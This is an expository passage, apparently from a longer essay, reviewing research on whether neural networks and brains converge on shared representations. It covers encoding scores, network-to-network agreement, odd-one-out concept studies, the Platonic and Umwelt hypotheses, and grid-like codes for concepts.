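Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguish the variables a system represents from the codes it uses to represent them. They expect any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs to represent round red objects in some form, because the task requires it. But a network can spread that information across its units in many ways, so they don't expect individual units to match across systems. Their view is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it predicts agreement only on variables that a task requires.

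Position is also an unusually favourable case. A step north has the same effect on position everywhere, and this regularity makes shifted lattices useful. Even if brains reuse grid-like signals for concepts, it is much less clear what the equivalent of a step would be. No single change both turns an oak into an ash and turns a friend into a stranger. Even for position, grid cells seem to lose their regular lattice in three-dimensional space.

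## Agreement between networks and brains from early vision to prefrontal cortex

The navigation studies concern only one variable, position. Vision allows a more direct test of the induction argument, which infers agreement about concepts from agreement about simple features. Visual signals pass through many stages between the primary visual cortex (V1) and the prefrontal cortex, and researchers can compare each stage with the layers of an artificial network. If agreement about edge detectors is a good guide to agreement about concepts, it should continue from one stage to the next.

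### Encoding scores and noise ceilings

The units of a network and the neurons of a brain don't come in matching pairs, so researchers need some rule for comparing them. The usual method is to show the same images to a network and to a person in a scanner, then try to predict the brain's responses from the network's. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, arrange the network's responses in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. The brain's responses form a table Y, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel, a small block of tissue whose activity the scanner records as one number. They then find the weights W that minimise

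‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fit the weights on some of the images, then use them to predict the responses to the others. The encoding score is the correlation, R, between the predicted and measured responses.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel's response to the same image varies between viewings. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from repeated viewings as S²/(S² + N), where S² is the variance that the images cause and N is the noise variance that remains after averaging the viewings. Suppose a single viewing has twice as much noise variance as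 signal variance. With one viewing, a perfect model could explain 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent, of the variance. Averaging three viewings cuts the noise variance to a third, which raises the ceiling to 1/(1 + 0.67), or 60 per cent. A model that explained 36 per cent of the variance would then reach 36/60, or 60 per cent, of the ceiling.

A network can get a high encoding score even when its responses differ greatly from the brain's, because the regression can reweight the network's units. Suppose system A has one unit that signals whether a picture shows an animal and another that signals whether it shows something red. Its responses are (1, 1) to a robin, (1, 0) to a rat and (0, 1) to a tomato, so the robin is equally far from the other two. In system B the animal unit responds three times as strongly, which gives (3, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the robin is three times as far from the tomato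 as from the rat. A regression can still predict each system's responses perfectly from the other's, by multiplying or dividing the animal unit's response by three.

Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between every pair of images in each system and correlates the two sets of distances. It has no fitting step, so A and B would get different results. But it can also exaggerate differences. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks may contain the same kinds of unit in different numbers, and extra copies of a unit change the distances without adding information. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, a 2025 paper on choosing such mappings, notes that there is still little consensus on the right method.

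Encoding scores also average over everything a brain area does. Two models could get the same score even if one predicted an area's response to brightness and the other its response to texture. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity that recurred reliably when a person saw the same images again, then measured how much of each pattern a prediction recovered. They used data from eight people who viewed 515 images, covering areas from V1 to V4, an intermediate stage. Predictions from another person's brain recovered about 96 per cent of the most reliable pattern and 87 per cent of the top ten combined. In some cases, a trained network and a network with random weights predicted a brain about equally well but recovered different patterns.

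### Eight networks compared with the whole cortex

Most earlier comparisons used ready-made networks that differed in architecture, training data and objective at once. Raugel and colleagues instead trained from scratch eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. Five versions ranged from 21 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and learned from a collection of 1.7 billion photographs. The other three had 300 million parameters each, and each learned from 10 million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

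They compared these networks with two kinds of brain recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) locates activity precisely but tracks it slowly. The fMRI data came from eight people who had each viewed 10,000 scenes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track how a response changes within a fraction of a second. The MEG data came from four people who had viewed 22,500 images.

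In the largest network, the encoding score averaged over voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The best voxel reached 0.45. The network's early layers tended to predict areas near V1 best, and its later layers tended to predict areas farther from V1 best, though the correlation was modest (0.38). The order of the layers matched the timing of the brain's responses much more closely (0.96). Both correlations were negative at the start of training, so this ordering developed during training.

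To compare how quickly the network came to match different brain areas, Raugel and colleagues measured each area's half-time, the point in training at which its encoding score reached half of its final value. Half-times were shorter for V1 and V2 than for prefrontal areas. Across areas, half-time had a correlation of 0.91 with straight-line distance from V1. It was also longer in areas that expand more between infancy and adulthood (0.88), so the researchers suggested that the network's training might mirror some of the brain's development.

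Each area's half-time is measured against its own final score, so the later half-times of high-level areas don't imply that those areas match less well in the end. Suppose the score for V1 ends at 0.40 and passes 0.20 after 1 per cent of training, while the score for a prefrontal area ends at 0.10 and passes 0.05 after 4 per cent. If the prefrontal score had risen at the same relative pace to 0.40, its half-time would still be 4 per cent. The final scores can't show whether high-level areas match less well either, because the study did not divide them by a noise ceiling. A low score in prefrontal cortex could mean that the network represents something different, or only that the recordings there are noisier.

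It is also unclear what aspect of prefrontal activity the network predicts. The people in the scanner had to say whether they had seen each picture before. If a prefrontal area responded more strongly to memorable pictures, a network that could distinguish faces from blank walls would predict some of the area's activity, because faces are more memorable, without having any concept of memorability. Raugel and colleagues say the meaning of these brain representations is still an open question.

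Increasing network size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average encoding score only from 0.096 to 0.107, and most of the gain came in higher-level areas such as the prefrontal cortex. In V1 and V2, only the smallest networks improved significantly with size. This gives some support to the shared pressure argument, since networks with more capacity came closer to the brain in the areas furthest from the eyes.

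The three networks trained on different images all had higher encoding scores after training, so some of what they learned was common to very different kinds of image. But the network trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, in both V1 and a prefrontal area. If V1 reflected only the edges that nearly all images contain, the network trained on satellite images should have matched it about as well. The result fits Bosch and colleagues' view that systems agree to the extent that their surroundings and needs overlap.

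The choice of test images might also explain this result. They were all everyday pictures, which resembled the training images of only one of the three networks. The satellite network might have scored better if people had looked at satellite images in the scanner.

Some of the match in early vision may not come from learning. In the DINOv3 study, the untrained network already had a third of its final average score. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that training with labels lowered the match with V1 under all four learning rules tested, including standard backpropagation. The paper attributes the initial match to the architecture, in which small filters scan the image and later steps pool their outputs. DINOv3 has a different architecture and learns without labels, which may be why training had the opposite effect on it. A match that exists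 before a network has seen any images can't be evidence that the structure of the world produced it.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Comparing networks with one another avoids the noise of brain recordings. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories. The copies had the same architecture, saw the same images in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached an accuracy of about 85 per cent.

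For each layer, Mehrer and colleagues measured the distance between the responses to every pair of 1,000 test images, and calculated how much of the variance in these distances two networks shared. The first layers were very similar. By the last layer, the shared variance had fallen to 44 per cent (a correlation of about 0.66). The drop was about as large as when they trained networks on entirely separate sets of images from the same categories. In a second architecture, the shared variance fell only to 71 per cent. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, it fell as low as 62 per cent but recovered to 84 per cent in the second-to-last layer. Agreement therefore tends to fall with depth, but how far it falls depends on the architecture, and the decline isn't always steady.

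The networks differed mostly within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to the images in each category and compared the distances between these averages, the networks shared 88 per cent of the variance in the last layer, twice as much as for individual images. So two networks might place cats at similar distances from dogs and lorries, but differ in which cats they place closest together.

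The labels don't explain why the networks agree on the distances between categories. In the labels, a cat is as different from a dog as from a lorry, so any consistent pattern in the distances must come from the images or the architecture. This agreement is therefore better evidence for shared high-level structure than all the networks' ability to recognise cats, which their training required. However, people chose the ten categories.

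*Dogs aren't Cars* draws a similar distinction using centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure of how similarly two systems relate a set of images. When the images span many categories, a high CKA score mostly reflects both networks' ability to separate the categories. When the images show only breeds of dog, disagreements between architectures become visible. The networks with the least capacity agreed most closely by CKA, which the paper attributes to their having no room for anything beyond what the task demands. This constraint is one form of shared pressure, but the result suggests that agreement on details could weaken as networks gain capacity.

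Agreement between Mehrer and colleagues' networks was high after the first pass through the training images, then fell with further training as accuracy rose. The categories constrained where each network placed the groups of images, but not how it arranged the images within a group.

In the newer comparisons, Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement declined with depth in several architectures. They also used a stricter measure that pairs individual units without mixing them. With this measure, correlations in networks trained on ImageNet were 0.72 to 0.80 in the best-matched layers and 0.20 to 0.29 in the worst. They then applied similar measures to brain responses from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Agreement between the people's brains fell from V1 to the high-level areas that process objects, even after correction for the noise ceiling. Some of this decline may occur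 because the same high-level area is hard to locate in different brains.

If people's brains differ more from one another at higher levels, we should expect networks to match them less well there. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports that the more closely people's brains agreed in an area while they looked at scenes, the better vision models matched that area.

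In both networks and people, agreement declines from edges to objects, so agreement about edges overestimates agreement at higher levels. This is the pattern that would most weaken the induction argument. Yamins and Nayebi's theory offers one reason for the decline, which is that later stages amplify a slight disagreement between two networks when the task depends on those stages.

Two people whose high-level visual areas respond differently can still agree almost perfectly about which animals are dogs, so falling scores don't mean that concepts diverge. The scores probably understate agreement about concepts, because they compare codes and two people can represent the same variable with different codes. But if different codes in high-level areas are weak evidence that concepts differ, then similar codes in V1 are also weak evidence that concepts match, which weakens the original argument.

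### Are better models more like brains?

If efficient prediction pushes all capable systems towards the same representations, then networks should become more brain-like as they improve. Yu and colleagues found this when they compared vision models with human fMRI recordings. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also predicted brain responses better and agreed more with one another. In two higher visual areas that respond to bodies, the large models' median score was roughly 60 per cent of the noise ceiling.

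Most of these models belonged to one family, ConvNeXt. Within that family, larger models and those trained on more data matched the brain better. These trends held, but more weakly, when Yu and colleagues pooled four families. Models from the same family agreed with one another much more than models from different families did, so architecture still strongly influenced what they learned.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend across 594 vision models. ImageNet accuracy correlated with similarity to the brain at 0.53 and accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in similarity between models. The gains in similarity became smaller as accuracy rose. Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, so the criticism in *Dogs aren't Cars* may apply. Better classifiers may match the brain mainly because both separate the main categories.

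*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that the trend has reversed. The best predictions of neurons' responses in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the best networks explained about half of the variance in the responses. Networks more accurate than that predicted the responses less well.

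Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings. Of these networks, 111 classified images as accurately as people and four did better. One of the four, released in 2023, matched the monkey neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better match among the less accurate networks, but none of the design features the researchers examined explained which of the more accurate networks matched best.

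The figure of 60 per cent does not contradict this, because it measures how close models are to the ceiling, not whether the newest ones are still improving. It also leaves 40 per cent of the predictable variance unexplained. The positive correlations are also compatible with a decline among the best models. For example, if five models have accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent and brain scores of 30, 42, 50, 48 and 46, the correlation is 0.76, even though the brain scores fall after the third model.

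Some disagreement remains, because Yu and colleagues found that accuracy and brain scores rose together within ConvNeXt, a family of fairly modern networks. The disagreement could come from the recordings, since an fMRI voxel averages over very many neurons and may miss differences that show up in single cells. It could also come from the choice of models, since scaling up one design may bring it closer to the brain even if the most accurate current designs are moving away from it.

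Another study suggests that encoding scores may no longer be able to answer the question. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. In almost all visual areas, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. A model can do this even if it is well below the noise ceiling, because the other person's recording has its own noise and the two brains differ. Several of the top models had little in common in architecture, data or training objective.

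Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second test. In people, each visual area closely resembles some areas of another person's brain and only slightly resembles others. This profile of resemblances was very stable from person to person. A network layer that truly corresponds to V1 should resemble each of the other areas as much as V1 does. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models that scored equally on the first test differed sharply on the second. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without working the way the brain does.

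Linsley and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that the most accurate networks rely on different evidence from people. In an online game, they asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that identify the object, then compared those parts with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. A network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images matched people best, capturing about half of the variance in their choices. The match dropped steeply in more accurate networks. Some of the networks relied on backgrounds and even watermarks.

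Two observers can use different evidence and still track the same variable. If "dog" is a natural latent, one might recognise a dog by its ears and the other by its tail, and both would be tracking the dog. But a watermark shows where a photograph came from, so a network that relies on it is tracking the photograph's source, which happens to correlate with the right label in that collection.

Linsley and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding networks for relying on the same parts of the image as people while they learned to classify. These networks made more human-like decisions and better predicted the monkey neurons' responses. So the architecture could learn the features people use, but training on labelled photographs alone had not produced them.

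## Object concepts in people, vision models and language models

Brain recordings make it hard to separate what a system represents from how the system encodes it. Psychologists can avoid much of this problem by asking people which things are alike and inferring from the answers which properties they compare. Researchers can run the same test on people, image classifiers and chatbots, even if each encodes objects differently.

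### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. They might not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

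Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. These cover only 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so a statistical model has to fill in the rest. The model gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions. To get the similarity sᵢⱼ of objects i and j, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the products. The probability that a participant pairs i with j and rejects k is then

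exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink. A tomato has weights (2, 0), milk (1, 2), wine (0, 2) and a table (0, 0). The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 to both, so participants should pair the tomato with the milk 79 per cent of the time. If wine replaces the table, that figure falls to 12 per cent, because wine and milk have a similarity of 4.

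The fitting procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the actual answers as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes most weights to zero. The dimensions come from this fitting, and people name them afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest weights on each one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for 66 human dimensions, including "animal-related", "valuable or precious" and "red". Some names combine two properties, such as "wood-related or brown", so a dimension isn't always a single concept.

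Two systems can represent the same variables but give different answers because they rely on different variables when answering. For example, someone who groups a tomato with cheese rather than with a fire engine can still see that the tomato and the fire engine are both red.

### How models answer

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the task to VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They recorded the responses of its second-to-last layer to 24,102 pictures of the same 1,854 objects. In each triplet, they paired the two pictures with the most similar responses. From 20 million of these pairings, they derived 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people.

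Across all pairs of objects, the network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55. The best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and the rest matched progressively less well. Mahner and colleagues needed 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the overall agreement, so it did not come from just a few good matches.

Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is, such as food or technology. Many more of the network's dimensions than of the human ones concerned how an object looks, or a mixture of the two. Raters judged this without knowing which dimensions came from people. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

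Even dimensions with the same name could differ. Some pictures of animals scored high on people's animal dimension but very low on the network's. The network's dimension also gave high weights to cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of captive animals often contain them. Mahner and colleagues had also used standard interpretability methods, such as mapping which parts of an image affected a dimension most, and these had suggested that the network's dimensions meant what their names implied. The mismatch became clear only when they compared the network's dimensions directly with people's.

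Du and colleagues gave the task to two chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. ChatGPT-3.5 read the name and a short description of each object, while Gemini saw the photographs. The researchers derived 66 dimensions for each, to match the 66 human ones:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini (images) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
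| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories, using the dimensions | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions per object needed to predict choices almost as well as all 66 | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

All three sets included dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. The human dimensions for red, white and black had no counterpart in either chatbot. The chatbots made some finer distinctions that people's answers did not, with separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, but may treat both as food when comparing them with a hammer.

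People therefore fall between the two kinds of model, relying more on meaning than an image classifier does and more on appearance than a chatbot does. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between language models and human ratings of about 4,442 words.

The chatbots in Du and colleagues' study are now old. According to *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, newer models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 organise meanings much as people do, though not exactly. Several small open models also matched people better than the much larger GPT-3.5, so size alone doesn't explain the agreement. None of the models easily reproduced the variation between people.

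This evidence bears much more directly on the natural abstraction hypothesis than evidence about edge detectors does, because it concerns categories such as animals and tools. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model could group sheep with cows because it found a natural category in the world or because people write about them in similar ways. The odd-one-out task can't distinguish these explanations. It shows that a system with a very different architecture can recover many human concepts from human language, but not that it would form them without that language.

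### Predicting visual cortex from captions

Language models can also predict activity in visual cortex. Researchers scan a person's brain while they view a photograph, and give a language model only a caption for it. The model turns the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A regression then predicts the brain's response to the photograph from the embedding, as it would from a vision model's responses.

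Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, reported that language models align with responses in high-level visual areas. According to Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, earlier work found that caption embeddings predicted activity in these areas as accurately as image features did. All of this work used captions of about 11 words written by online workers.

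Bavaresco and colleagues examined which captions and language models best predict brain responses in areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had viewed the same 906 images. They compared the workers' captions with five sets written by AI models that could see the images, and embedded all six sets with five language models trained only on text.

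The best caption embeddings predicted the responses almost as well as image features did. The workers' captions performed worst, and the best captions came from three AI models that wrote about 30 words or more and included more visual detail. Detail wasn't the only factor, because one set of AI captions was as short as the workers' and still did slightly better. Language models trained to represent the meaning of whole passages did better than those trained only to predict the next word. Caption embeddings also matched people's judgements of image similarity better than features from vision-only models did.

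These results count against the construction argument, which derives shared concepts from shared low-level features. A language model trained only on text has no edge detectors for photographs, so the similarity between its representations and those in visual cortex can't depend on them. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* also reports that the layers of language models, unlike those of vision models, do not follow the order of stages in the visual cortex. Systems can therefore represent the content of a scene similarly without processing it in the same steps.

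It is less clear how much of the content they agree on. A face-selective area responds more to a portrait than to a railway line, and a caption that mentions a smiling woman is enough to tell which of the two it describes. A caption is also a summary. Someone who writes "a train comes down the track" has chosen to mention the train and leave out the shape of each cloud. Even the AI captions came from models that had learned from human descriptions, so a language model that embeds a caption starts from concepts that people chose.

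Training on captions can also make a vision network more human-like. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared networks with the same architecture, images and starting weights. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's embeddings of captions. The second group matched people's similarity judgements better. Unlike category labels, the embeddings preserve some of the relations between scenes, such as the similarity between a kitchen and a dining room. Networks trained on identical images therefore learned different things depending on how people had described those images.

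### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Some researchers think that agreement between systems reflects the structure of the world more than it reflects these human influences. Chen and Bonner (2025), whose work Bosch and colleagues discuss, attribute the similarity of networks and brains to universal dimensions of vision, which they argue depend little on a network's architecture or training task. In this view, the dimensions that many systems share are the useful ones, and a dimension found in only one network is more likely to be an accident of its training.

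*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea beyond vision. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world. A network that models either well enough must represent that world, so networks trained on images and networks trained on text should become alike. Huh and colleagues expect this to happen as networks grow and take on more tasks, because more tasks leave fewer workable representations and larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

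They measured agreement by comparing nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbouring captions belonged to the ten neighbouring images. If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption have three neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all pairs.

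Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model or vision model was, the more it agreed with models of the other kind. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may carry different information, which would limit convergence. Touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, so a system that relied on touch could not fully converge with one that relied on sight.

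### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they have wider layers and more of them. When a layer has many units and the test has few images, measures such as CKA show some similarity even between unrelated sets of random numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the best match tends to be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

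To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, and then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance alone would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.44 with a threshold of 0.36. The large model seems to agree more, but both have a calibrated score of 0.125.

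Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which items are close to one another, but not on how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis requires a very strong form of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is a much weaker form.

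Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent or so. If the collection contains only a dozen cars, a car may have the same neighbours in both models because nothing else in the collection is similar. In a larger collection, its neighbours in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its neighbours in a language model might be captions about the same make of car.

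Koepke and colleagues tested this with a vision model and a language model that shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in the original collection, about 14 times the level expected by chance. In a collection of 15 million items, the two models shared only 0.8 per cent. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections, so agreement was still possible there. When the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, which is 150,000 out of 15 million, agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

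They also found that the trend Huh and colleagues had observed, in which more capable language models agree more with vision models, is weaker in newer models. The trend did not continue in recent language models when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued on two measures more closely related to predicting text. Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

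The division between coarse and fine agreement isn't absolute. Within a single ImageNet category, agreement between vision and language models on how the images were arranged still reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. For all the images together, it was lower, at 51 to 58 per cent.

Chance agreement is also a problem when models are trained on brain recordings. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. It compared these models' responses to recordings of six people watching a television series with vision and language models' responses to the same scenes. In one family of EEG models, larger models shared more nearest neighbours with a vision model. But the overlap expected by chance rose about as fast, so the overlap beyond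 chance did not consistently increase.

Waehner and colleagues estimated the chance level by shifting one whole recording in time relative to the other. Shuffling individual moments would have set that level too low, because a television scene and a person's brain activity both change gradually. With this correction, EEG models that captured more features of the brain signal agreed more with language models when measured by CKA, but not consistently when measured by nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for images and text. With only 14 EEG models and six people, it is too early to say which pattern is typical of brains.

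After these corrections, vision and language models still show real agreement about which broad kinds of thing belong together. Agreement only at this broad level is a problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts a single shared representation, but less so for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which treats concepts as compact summaries. Such summaries leave out most details, so two minds could share the concept of a car and still disagree about which two cars are most alike. A more serious objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis is that people may have put the shared categories into the data.

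### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues develop that objection in their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. An organism's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but they can't see red. According to the hypothesis, systems share representations to the extent that their Umwelten overlap.

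One hypothesis holds that all good systems approach one best representation, so a system that differs is either unfinished or wrong. Bosch and colleagues argue instead that many differences are systematic and useful. In their view, even a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would not represent the world as a person does. Bogong moths, for example, have visual neurons that help them steer by the stars, and people who learn to read develop a brain region that responds to written words. Image classifiers rely more on texture than people do.

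They also argue that the systems in most comparisons were similar to begin with. The networks learned from photographs, text and categories that people produced, and some of their features, such as processing in successive stages, were inspired by the brain. The pattern these studies found may therefore be specific to one cluster of similar systems rather than universal. More networks trained on the same kinds of data would not provide independent evidence.

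Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that bees and texture-biased classifiers are the wrong test. The hypothesis is about what happens as systems learn from more kinds of data and perform more tasks, and a bee does neither. Human influence on the data can't be the whole explanation, since DINOv3 networks trained only on satellite or cell images also predicted human brain activity better than untrained ones. Bosch and colleagues also accept that some features may be universal. For example, echoes, light and whiskers can all reveal a solid object in an animal's path. If a few very different senses are enough to find solid objects, broader experience might reveal many more shared categories.

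The best answer from the Umwelt side is that a model with greater capacity still has to select information. Bosch and colleagues predict that even a huge model containing every Umwelt at once would need some way to focus on the information relevant to a given creature, and that only parts of the model would resemble that creature's representations. For natural abstractions, this would mean that a capable AI system might contain human concepts among many others without using them to make its decisions.

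An experiment to separate the two hypotheses would have to vary capacity and human influence independently. Researchers could leave cameras, sonar and chemical sensors in a forest and record at random places and times, so that nobody chooses what to record. For each type of sensor, they would train networks of several sizes to predict the next readings, without captions or labels. They could also train some networks on each type to find food and others to avoid obstacles, to see how much goals matter.

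They would then compare how the networks grouped the same places, correcting for chance and using enough places to detect fine differences. These places should also be chosen at random, because testing on 200 familiar objects would reintroduce human categories. The sensors would also need to carry overlapping information, since training cannot recover what a sensor never recorded.

If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement between the sonar and camera networks should keep rising as the networks get larger and their training gets broader, even when their goals differ. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, the networks should cluster by sensor and goal, and the gaps between clusters should remain as the networks grow. The networks might instead all separate trees from boulders and open ground but arrange the trees differently. That would contradict the full Platonic hypothesis, but it would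 be much better evidence for natural abstractions than any agreement between models trained on people's photographs and sentences.

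## Grid-like codes and concept cells in human memory

The odd-one-out studies found that people and models group many of the same objects together, but they can't show how the brain organises its knowledge of them. According to the reuse argument, the brain organises this knowledge with the circuits that track position. In 2016, researchers reported the first sign in people that a grid-like code might extend to concepts.

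### Navigating a space of birds

In that experiment, Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens taught people bird drawings that differed only in the length of the neck and legs, so that each bird corresponded to a point on a plane. Some birds were paired with a Christmas symbol, and participants had to learn the pairings. As Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) describe in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, participants in the scanner watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for another four, and then chose the symbol paired with the bird it would have become.

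Each change of shape has a direction on the plane. If only the neck grows, the direction is 0 degrees, and if the neck and legs grow equally, it is 45 degrees. The researchers looked for brain activity that depended on this direction in the way expected from grid cells.

A voxel contains far too many neurons for fMRI to detect individual grid cells, but their lattice should affect the voxel's overall signal. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, and the lattices of neighbouring grid cells share an orientation. *Entorhinal‐based path integration selectively predicts midlife risk of Alzheimer's disease*, a paper that uses the same method, explains that movement along the lattice's axes makes some cells fire a lot and others a little, while movement between the axes makes all of them fire moderately. This difference affects the fMRI signal only if the signal isn't proportional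 to total firing. Suppose two cells fire 10 times and 0 times during movement along the axes, and 5 times each during movement between them. The total is 10 in both cases, but a signal that summed the squares of the cells' firing would be 100 along the axes and 50 between them.

The predicted signal is proportional to

cos(6(θ − φ))

where θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the person's grid. If φ is 15 degrees, the signal peaks at 15, 75 and 135 degrees and so on, with troughs halfway between. Researchers usually estimate φ from part of the data and then check whether the same value predicts the rest.

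In the bird task, the signal did rise and fall every 60 degrees in several brain regions. They included the entorhinal cortex, where rodents have grid cells, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These regions overlapped with those where an earlier study had found such a signal while people explored a virtual arena.

The published map of these regions is not good evidence on its own. Constantinescu (2016) explained in *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain* that the test behind the map was probably biased towards positive results, so the team used it only to choose regions for later analysis. The team also ran stronger tests of whether the grid had the same orientation in separate scans. In one of these, described in *Grid angle consistency between separate sessions acquired within the same day*, they estimated the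 orientation from the vmPFC in one session and tested it on another, with less than half an hour between the two.

Even a reliable 60-degree signal is indirect evidence of grid cells. Neurons that preferred six evenly spaced directions of change would produce the same signal, even if they didn't fire at the points of a lattice. The signal also appears in parts of the human cortex where rodent studies give no reason to expect grid cells.

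### Later experiments

Researchers have since reported similar signals for smells, social rank, made-up words and the value of choices. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) looked for similar signals for emotion. Eighteen people watched one facial expression change into another, or read two phrases in sequence, and judged changes in valence (how pleasant the emotion was) and arousal (how intense it was).

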